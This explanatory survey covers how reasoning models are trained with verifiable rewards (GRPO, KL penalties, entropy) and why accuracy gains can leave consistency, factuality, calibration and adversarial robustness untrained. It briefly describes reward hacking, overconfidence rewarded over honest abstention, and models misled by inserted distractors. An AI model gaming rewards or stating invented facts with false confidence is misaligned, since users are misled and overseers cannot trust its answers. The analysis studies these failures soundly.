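# Logical consistency, factuality, calibration and adversarial robustness in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

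## How reasoning models are trained, and the four properties beyond accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working in a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. OpenAI popularised this type of model in 2024 with o1, and the strongest language models now work this way. Developers produce this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answers are correct, and the training makes those attempts more likely.

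Reinforcement learning has made reasoning models very good at mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check an answer. But the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. People who rely on an answer usually also want it to stay the same when they reword the question (logical consistency), and they want the facts in the reasoning to be true (factuality). Answers the model gives with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time (calibration), and a misleading remark in the question shouldn't change the answer (adversarial robustness). High accuracy doesn't guarantee any of these properties, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning improves or harms them.

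### What the reward checks

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It draws each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so asking the same question twice usually produces two different responses. A rollout is one complete response, from the start of the chain of thought to the end of the answer.

Training on rollouts requires a way to score them. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced that network with a simple checking function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else.

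The best-known open example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. For a mathematics problem, its checker compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. The training set contained 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It contained no mathematical proofs because the developers could not easily check whether a proof was correct. They also did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because they had seen that a model trained for long enough finds ways to score well on them without answering well, which is called reward hacking.

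For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's model trained most purely by reinforcement learning, the only other reward was for following the required format. The content of the reasoning was not itself rewarded or penalized. This is still the standard account of RLVR. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) describes it as relying solely on the correctness of the model's prediction.

### One training step

The algorithm behind these models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step starts with a question and a group of rollouts, 16 of them in DeepSeek-AI's training. The checker gives each rollout its reward r_i. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each one did than the group as a whole, a quantity called the advantage:

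A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage rises to nearly +4, while the other fifteen get about −0.25 each. The formula therefore puts the most weight on the rare outcome, whether that is a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

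Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to A_i. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a successful response is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. The "clip" in the full formula limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

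GRPO also subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one from which training started. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference to increase reward. However, DeepSeek-AI gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change considerably over a long run.

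DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 512 rollouts on 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the developers had given the model no examples of checking its own work.

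### Three training routes

Reasoning models don't all go through this procedure in the same way, and studies that compare them with ordinary models often mix three kinds of training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sort models by kind of training before comparing them. The DeepSeek family includes an example of each kind.

DeepSeek-R1 was first trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and then by reinforcement learning. The initial fine-tuning, called a "cold start", used a few thousand examples of long reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the cold start teaches the format and keeps later training stable, whereas DeepSeek-AI says that it was mainly a product decision, because users prefer reasoning that they can read, in one language and in the first person.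 After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model went through another round of fine-tuning and then a second round of reinforcement learning, which added learned models of human preference near the end. Despite these extra stages, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the dominant recipe, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

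DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its reasoning was strong but hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought.

DeepSeek-AI made the smaller models with names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by distillation. It fine-tuned existing models from other developers on 800,000 examples so that they learned to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning on reasoning.

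Model names don't show these differences. Yao and colleagues class Qwen3-32B as fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-14B as distilled. If a distilled model is overconfident or makes factual errors, that is evidence about imitation and gives little direct evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. The two are not completely separate, however. DeepSeek-AI built R1's cold-start examples by filtering and rewriting the output of R1-Zero, so the supervised stage was already passing on behaviors that reinforcement learning had produced.

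### Accuracy, and how high it has risen

Accuracy in what follows means pass@1, the probability that a single rollout gives the correct answer. Since one rollout is a noisy sample, evaluators draw several and average:

pass@1 = (1/k) × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)

where p_i is 1 if the i-th response is correct and 0 if not. DeepSeek-AI used 64 responses per question for AIME, then averaged over the questions, and R1 scored 79.8%.

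An average like that can hide a good deal. One model might solve 24 of 30 problems every time and never solve the other six. Another might have an 80% chance on each of the 30. Both score 80%, but only one of them gives dependable answers to the questions it can do. (A stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all of k rollouts on the same question are correct, tells the two apart.)

Researchers also disagree about what a rise in pass@1 consists of. In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe work by Yue and others, who found that the base model catches up if it gets enough tries per question. On that reading, RLVR mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Other experiments in the survey found solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model had not produced, and more recent work suggests that the outcome depends on which basic skills the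 model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

Reasoning models now do well on mathematics much harder than high-school competitions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Lee, of the research group Epoch AI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on the mathematics version of the group's capabilities index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead on software engineering.

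Then in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records four further machine checks that finished without an error. DeepSeek-AI had left proofs out of its training set as too hard to check. They now come with a check on every line, unlike the ordinary answers people get from these models.

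### One question, four properties

Suppose a model is asked how many days after lift-off Apollo 11 splashed down. The question has a definite answer, 8, because the rocket left on 16 July 1969 and the capsule came down on 24 July. The model usually answers 8 and adds that it is 90% sure. Because its answers are usually correct, it does well on pass@1.

Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction between a model's answers. A model that says Apollo 11 splashed down 8 days after liftoff should also answer 8 when asked how many days before splashdown the mission lifted off. The term also covers contradictions within a single response, such as a chain of thought that works out 8 followed by a final answer of 9. Strong models are still sometimes inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts,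 grouped into families of four related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across a family. Part of this drop is expected, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct will all be correct only about 89% of the time. The exam was also built from seed questions that at least one leading model had answered incorrectly. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who needs the answer to be right every time.

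The model might also get the dates wrong, putting the launch on 17 July and the splashdown on 25 July, and subtract to get 8. An automatic check of the final answer would give this response full reward, even though both dates are false. Factuality is the degree to which a model's statements about the world are true, and a false or unsupported statement presented as fact is a hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to defeat GPT-4, an earlier model, and the ones R1 didn't answer correctly may include some it declined to answer (abstention). DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model, scored lower on SimpleQA, at 24.9%. The gap between R1's two scores therefore shows that skill at mathematics doesn't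 bring knowledge of obscure facts with it, but not that reinforcement learning destroyed any of that knowledge.

A single answer cannot show whether a model's "90% sure" is justified. One has to collect all the answers to which the model attached 90% and count how many are right. If nine in ten are, the model is well calibrated at that level. Measures such as expected calibration error and the Brier score summarize such counts in a single number. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found reasoning models reasonably well calibrated on older, easier tests and generally overconfident on harder ones, where their stated confidence was typically above 85%. The good results may slightly overstate the models' calibration, since a model that reports about 90% on every question will look well calibrated on any test where it gets about 90% right. Here too, reinforcement learning may not be the cause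 of the overconfidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found lower calibration error in models trained by reinforcement learning than in counterparts that had only supervised fine-tuning.

Finally, putting an irrelevant sentence such as "Apollo 12 flew for ten days" in front of the question doesn't change the right answer, which is still 8. Adversarial robustness means keeping a correct answer when the input has been chosen to cause a mistake, whereas consistency concerns innocent rewording. The misleading material can be in the question, in a user's objection or in the reasoning itself. In tests described in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), Li and Goyal inserted a short distracting or corrupted passage into an otherwise correct chain of thought. Strong mathematics models could then fail badly on questions they had previously answered correctly, often by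 following the inserted error instead of checking it. Pressure in conversation can also cause mistakes, though less uniformly. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried several kinds of pressure on nine leading reasoning models. Most held up significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

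## What a reward for correct answers leaves untrained

Under RLVR, two responses with the same final answer earn the same reward, even if one used sound steps and the other contained a lucky mistake, or if one states a doubt that the other leaves out. Training makes both responses more probable by the same rule. This is the general reason consistency, factuality, calibration and robustness can fail to improve when accuracy does.

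### One group of eight rollouts

Take the Apollo 11 question again: how many days after lift-off did the capsule splash down? Suppose the model produces these eight rollouts.

| Rollouts | Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | True dates, correct subtraction | 8 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Both dates a day late, correct subtraction | 8 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | A wrong date, stated with confidence | 9 | 0 | −0.77 |
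| 1 | No memory of the dates | "I don't know" | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight responses are correct, so the mean reward is 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the other five gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so the false sentence "Apollo 11 lifted off on 17 July" gets +1.29, the same as the true sentence that gives the date as 16 July. The four wrong responses probably contain true sentences as well, about the crew or the Pacific Ocean, and the update makes those less probable. The reward therefore provides no separate training signal for factuality.

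The honest "I don't know" gets the same −0.77 as a confident "9". Over many groups it does worse than guessing, because only a guess can be right.

The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence either. The checker compares the final answer with 8, so "8, and I'm 55% sure" gets the same reward as "8, and I'm certain". But if confident wording happens to accompany right answers in training, the updates make it more common in general, including on questions that the model gets wrong.

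The reward does not depend on logical consistency, so a chain of thought that works out 9 but gives 8 as the final answer still gets +1.29. All eight rollouts also answer the same wording of one question, so the group includes neither the reversed version (how many days before splashdown did the mission lift off?) nor the version with the distracting sentence about Apollo 12. A developer could add both to the training set, but each would form its own group, and the formula does not compare answers across groups. Training improves only one kind of consistency, agreement between repeated answers to the same wording, because a model that is nearly always right nearly always gives the same answer.

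### Why sound reasoning can still gain

Equal treatment inside one group doesn't settle what happens over millions of rollouts, because sound reasoning usually ends in the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning gets the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, p_c the share of responses whose reasoning is sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group the average advantages are:

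sound reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p_c(α − β)/σ

If α is larger than β, sound reasoning gains on average and unsound reasoning loses. This is consistent with the equal scores in the Apollo group. Both responses with sound reasoning were right, so α = 1, and one of the other six was right, so β = 1/6. Those six average −0.43, although the one that was right gains.

To test this, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had a smaller reasoning model judge the chains of thought. The share of correct responses with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Progress slows at this point, probably because α − β in the formula is close to zero once flawed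 reasoning also reaches the right answer nearly every time. When every answer in a group is right, the advantages are all zero.

The theorem also depends on α being larger than β, which the paper concedes may not always hold. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out what happens at a single step. Their simplified model picks one of a fixed set of operations at each step and learns only from successful rollouts. Whether training makes a step more probable depends on one ratio:

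ρ = P(answer passes the check, given the step) / P(answer passes the check, without the step)

Training reinforces the step if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. Whether the step is true matters only through its effect on the final check. When the correct steps have a clear advantage, training recovers the whole correct chain, and the number of updates this takes grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can converge on a wrong chain.

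Suppose a model habitually counts both the first day and the last. Counting from 16 July to 24 July, it gets 9, which fails the check. If it starts from a false launch date of 17 July, it gets 8, which passes. Unless training corrects the counting first, it will teach the model that Apollo 11 left on 17 July. Outcome rewards can make a false statement more common in this way only if a second error cancels the first.

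Real training runs show milder versions of this problem. In one experiment in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), rewarding the right answer and format raised the share of responses containing Python code from 35.1% to nearly 100%, but the model did not work through that code to get its answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR does not generally make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning.

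### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reasoning models hallucinate more often than their ordinary counterparts, and they attribute the difference to how outcome rewards work. Their analysis uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO. REINFORCE multiplies the reward of a sampled response by ∇log π, the change in the model's weights that would make the response more probable. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights.

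They begin with noise. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the update is zero with probability 1 − p and a jump of size ‖∇log π‖ with probability p. Its variance is therefore about

p(1 − p) × ‖∇log π‖²

This variance is low when p is small, not extremely high as the theorem states. It equals p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The ratio of the variance to the square of the average update, (1 − p)/p, does grow, from 1 at p = 0.5 to 99 at p = 0.01. The proof shows only this weaker point, that the variance is high relative to the mean.

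The corrected version also applies to GRPO. With 16 rollouts and p = 0.01, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer and provide no learning signal, while the rare success gets a very large advantage. This makes learning from hard questions erratic. But this noise does not push the model toward false statements over true ones, so it explains slow or unstable training better than it explains hallucination.

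The next theorem is about entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. For the next token, it is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. Li and Ng argue that a model that rarely succeeds has to keep sampling a wide range of responses, so its entropy must stay above some minimum, and that this randomness raises the risk of hallucination.

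The first half is reasonable as advice, since the model needs to keep exploring if training is to discover right answers. But the proof doesn't establish the theorem's claim that maximizing the reward will enforce this minimum. The reward gives no credit for exploration, and a model can stop exploring and fail to improve. The step from randomness to hallucination is also loosely argued, since a model can vary its wording a great deal without varying its facts.

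The last theorem is mathematically correct. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 1, every rollout gets a reward of 0, so the gradient is zero and the model doesn't learn. GRPO has the same problem, because eight identical failures all get an advantage of zero. Li and Ng call such states "spurious local optima", though they also note that a reward of 0 is strictly a minimum, surrounded by a plateau.

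A model on this plateau was already likely to give the wrong answer. The rewards on that question didn't cause this, since REINFORCE never reinforces a wrong answer. The theorem therefore explains why training may leave an old falsehood in place, but not why falsehoods become more frequent, which is what Li and Ng set out to explain. Barzilai and colleagues' account of cancelling errors comes closer to explaining that increase.

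The last two theorems are also in some tension, since hallucination comes from too much randomness in one and too much certainty in the other. Both could be true of different questions, but then finding either high or low entropy would seem to confirm the theory.

### Does training raise or lower entropy?

A rival account involves only the second danger. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident by concentrating probability on very few responses. They offer a proof that, if the objective has no term to protect entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

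This is also too strong. If two responses are both correct, a model that gives each of them half the time has an expected reward of 1, the maximum. There is always an optimal model that gives only one response, but here many others are also optimal.

The concentration must come from elsewhere, and there are two plausible sources. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy falls when training rewards tokens that were already probable and rises when it rewards rare ones. Since a model samples its probable tokens more often and these are often good choices, entropy usually falls.

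The other source is limited capacity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained tiny models that choose each token by looking only at the previous one. In all eight runs, each from a random starting point, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while entropy fell towards 0. The tiny model that best matched the full variety of valid outputs, by one standard measure, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. A model that small can't be both varied and reliable, and the reward depends only on reliability.

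Measurements mostly support the low-entropy account. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without a KL penalty. Entropy fell to nearly zero in all of them, and the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the average drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A year later, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) still describes entropy collapse as a frequent problem with GRPO. Ma and colleagues measured confidence directly as they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

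Those results are correlations within a training run. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) manipulated entropy directly by adding a small bonus or penalty for it while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities the model gave to both its correct and incorrect responses, and narrowed the gap between them. The entropy penalty made this overconfidence worse, while the bonus made it milder. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of entropy contributes to poor calibration, at least in this model.

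In the same experiments, when Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy had collapsed. The loss of entropy therefore doesn't seem necessary for gains in accuracy, although Hu and colleagues' survey takes Cui's results to mean that the gains come solely from it. Cui and colleagues say that other set-ups show different entropy patterns, so their result shouldn't be read as a law.

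Entropy can even rise during training. GRPO's clip normally limits the growth in a token's probability to about 20% per round of updates, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A setting called Clip-Higher raises this limit, so rare tokens in successful responses can gain more. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this was enough to make entropy rise. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse in Qwen3-8B but that performance later stalled, which the paper attributes to an entropy explosion.

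*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence of this kind. They picked training set-ups in which the reward eventually collapsed, and found a sharp rise in entropy each time. Blocking the updates that raise entropy kept training stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also blocked the updates that lower entropy, collapse came sooner than with no intervention, at about step 250 instead of step 500 for one model.

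High entropy is therefore a danger. In YSS and colleagues' runs, the model got worse at the task itself, and its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps. Li and Ng's theory concerns a different failure, in which a model starts making things up on the way to becoming accurate.

Part of the dispute arises because studies use one name for different measurements. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some models' token choices became more uncertain on average (higher entropy) while their final answers became more uniform. This can happen because a model can phrase its working in many ways and still always reach the same answer. Averages also hide differences between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), the tokens that the base model had been most uncertain about tended to gain the most entropy.

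Variety in final answers matters more for calibration than variety in wording, and the evidence suggests that RLVR makes final answers less varied. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small models and grouped them by final answer. After RLVR, the answers were less varied at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer, which would mislead a user who asked it several times and took agreement as a sign that the answer was correct.

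### Training with and without the KL penalty

If the trouble is that training moves the model too far in directions the reward doesn't check, holding it closer to where it started should help. The KL penalty does this, and its effect has an exact form. With a penalty of weight β, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model as

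π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y and R(y) is its reward. Responses with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so they keep their original odds. If the starting model gave the sound Apollo response twice as often as the one with false dates, the ideal trained model does too. The penalty doesn't remove the false dates, but it stops them from crowding out the true ones.

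Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measured the effect of dropping the penalty, as many recent training recipes do. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH training set, with the penalty (β = 0.04) and without it (β = 0). They tested mathematics by pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and factuality with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between that confidence and accuracy. The results for GRPO follow.

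| Model | MATH solved (pass@4) | TruthfulQA questions answered wrongly | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 41.0% | 51.1% | 0.102 |
| 3B, with KL penalty | 51.0% | 52.0% | 0.125 |
| 3B, without KL penalty | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.210 |
| 7B, before training | 49.8% | 43.6% | 0.089 |
| 7B, with KL penalty | 60.2% | 42.4% | 0.095 |
| 7B, without KL penalty | 72.4% | 58.8% | 0.145 |

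Both models gained about twice as much in mathematics without the penalty as with it, but they also gave many more wrong answers to factual questions and became clearly worse calibrated. Factuality hardly changed when the penalty was used. The pattern was the same for DAPO and a third algorithm, GSPO, at both model sizes. In the 3B model, token entropy fell to nearly zero without the penalty but levelled off well above zero with it.

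Li and colleagues also trained the 3B model, without the penalty, on only correct or only wrong responses. Training on only correct responses raised the MATH score to 50%, but wrong answers on TruthfulQA rose to 62.1% and the model became overconfident. Training on only wrong responses was worse on every measure. The MATH score dropped to 29%, TruthfulQA errors reached 69%, and the model gave even its correct answers with low confidence. This is probably because every token of a failed response, including the true statements and well-formed steps, gets a negative advantage (−0.77 in the eight-rollout example). Low entropy therefore explains only part of the damage, and some of it looks more like forgetting.

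The table doesn't show that better mathematics has to come with more factual errors. The models with the penalty also learned less, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from the effect of having changed less overall. The ordinary penalty grows without limit as a token becomes more probable than it was in the starting model, which discourages any new way of reasoning. The paper's own method, CARE-RFT, compares the trained model with a mixture of itself and the starting model, which caps the penalty's push against such increases. The 3B model trained this way kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and avoided most of the harm, solving 60.0% of MATH, getting 53.5% of TruthfulQA wrong and having an ECE of 0.132.

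These are small models from one family, trained on one set of mathematics problems. The ordinary penalty also works better in some settings than in others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty (β = 0.3) on a 0.5-billion-parameter model preserved variety on one task without hurting performance. On a mathematics task, it cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while a method that replays earlier correct solutions reached 81.6%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers the explanation that staying close to the starting model helps if that model is already capable and holds training back if it is weak. DeepSeek-R1's penalty had a fortieth of the weight used in CARE-RFT, so its training may be closer to the runs without a penalty, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

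The CARE-RFT result fits what the eight rollouts prove. A model earns the full reward if it always answers the Apollo question with true dates, a correct subtraction and an honest statement of its confidence, but it earns the same reward if it invents two dates eight days apart and claims to be certain. Declining to answer is the only honest behavior that loses reward. Apart from that case, an outcome reward allows accuracy to diverge from the other properties but does not by itself cause the divergence. Whether they diverge in a given model depends on the habits it starts with and on whatever else in the training preserves them.

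## Whether answers agree across repeated runs, rewordings and related questions

Researchers test logical consistency in three ways. They can ask a model the same question several times, such as how many days after lift-off Apollo 11 splashed down, and check whether its answer changes. They can reword the question without changing its logic. Or they can ask separate questions whose answers constrain each other, such as whether the mission lasted more than a week and whether it lasted a week or less. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself, and researchers can detect this without knowing how long the mission lasted.

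A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that always picks its most probable next token will give the same answer on every run, but that answer may change when the question is reworded. Most benchmarks count a set of answers as consistent only if every answer is correct, so their scores don't distinguish contradictory answers from ones that are consistent but wrong.

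### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test of repeated answers is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. It has 136 families of prompts, each with a seed and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. A family tests whether a model that has a skill can use it every time. A model that fails one of the four prompts hasn't contradicted itself, because the right answers differ.

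A seed qualified for the exam only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 answered it incorrectly at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to fail. At least one model from a slightly larger panel had to answer each variant incorrectly. The scores therefore measure performance on weak spots rather than everyday questions, although 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting prompts.

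Four people tried each candidate seed with pen and paper, without a calculator or web search, and got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues then dropped each family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its seed, and an audit for ambiguous or faulty questions removed another 115. On the 136 seeds that remained, people had been right 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute. That figure is partly a result of the selection, since no remaining seed could score below 75%. It is still lower than the best model's single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% on the whole exam.

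The human testers never saw the variants and tried each seed only once, so their consistency wasn't measured. A person with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were independent would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time. The exam is good evidence that leading models still fail easy questions, but it doesn't establish that people are more consistent.

### How small error rates compound

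Kelly and colleagues sampled six rollouts per prompt. If c of n rollouts are correct, their estimate of pass^k, the chance that k rollouts are all correct, is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A prompt with five correct rollouts out of six has a pass@1 of 83%, but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that shortcut overestimates the true probability on average.

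For a family, the scores of the four prompts multiply:

family pass^k = pass^k(prompt 1) × pass^k(prompt 2) × pass^k(prompt 3) × pass^k(prompt 4)

Family pass^4 is therefore the probability that sixteen answers, four to each prompt, are all correct. If a model answers each of the four prompts six times and makes one mistake, it is correct 23 times out of 24, but its family pass^4 is 33%.

The table gives results for six of the 18 models at their highest thinking effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The fourth column is pass^4 raised to the fourth power, which is what the family score would be if failures on the four prompts were independent.

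| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 if prompts were independent | Family pass^4 observed | Family pass^4 at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 63.3% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
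| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on families of related questions. The gap widens mostly because per-answer accuracy multiplies across a family. A small part of the widening comes from the provider's safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's responses. Counting those responses as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

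Gemini 4 Carbon's failures cluster mostly within single prompts. Each answer has a 95.6% chance of being right, so if the answers were independent, the model would get all sixteen in a family right 49% of the time (0.956^16). It actually does so 80.5% of the time. Most of the difference arises because a model that answers a prompt correctly once will usually do so again. Gemini 4 Carbon gives four correct answers in a row to the same prompt 93.8% of the time, compared with 84% if they were independent.

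Failures cluster much less across the prompts of a family. If failures on the four prompts were independent, the score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is only about three points below the observed score. If the model failed because it lacked a skill, its failures would be concentrated in a few families, and the observed score would be much higher than 77.4%. For the 12 best models, the difference between the observed score and the one expected under independence is between 1.9 and 7.8 points. When one of these models fails in a family, it usually fails on only one prompt and answers the other three correctly on all six runs.

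### Steady failures, visual errors and thinking time

Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs. The other half comes from prompts that it got right on only some runs. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can avoid many of these mixed failures, but it doesn't help when the model fails every time.

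Models from different companies also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. The variant had passed the audit, so it is probably hard in some way that people don't notice, though it could have a fault that the reviewers missed.

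Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or paths and miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. Images appear in 58% of the families, so the overall score reflects visual perception as much as reasoning. In the families on mathematics and symbol manipulation, GPT-6.2 Astra has a family pass^4 of 98.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5%. The best models are now close to fully dependable on easy tasks of the kind that can be checked automatically in reinforcement learning.

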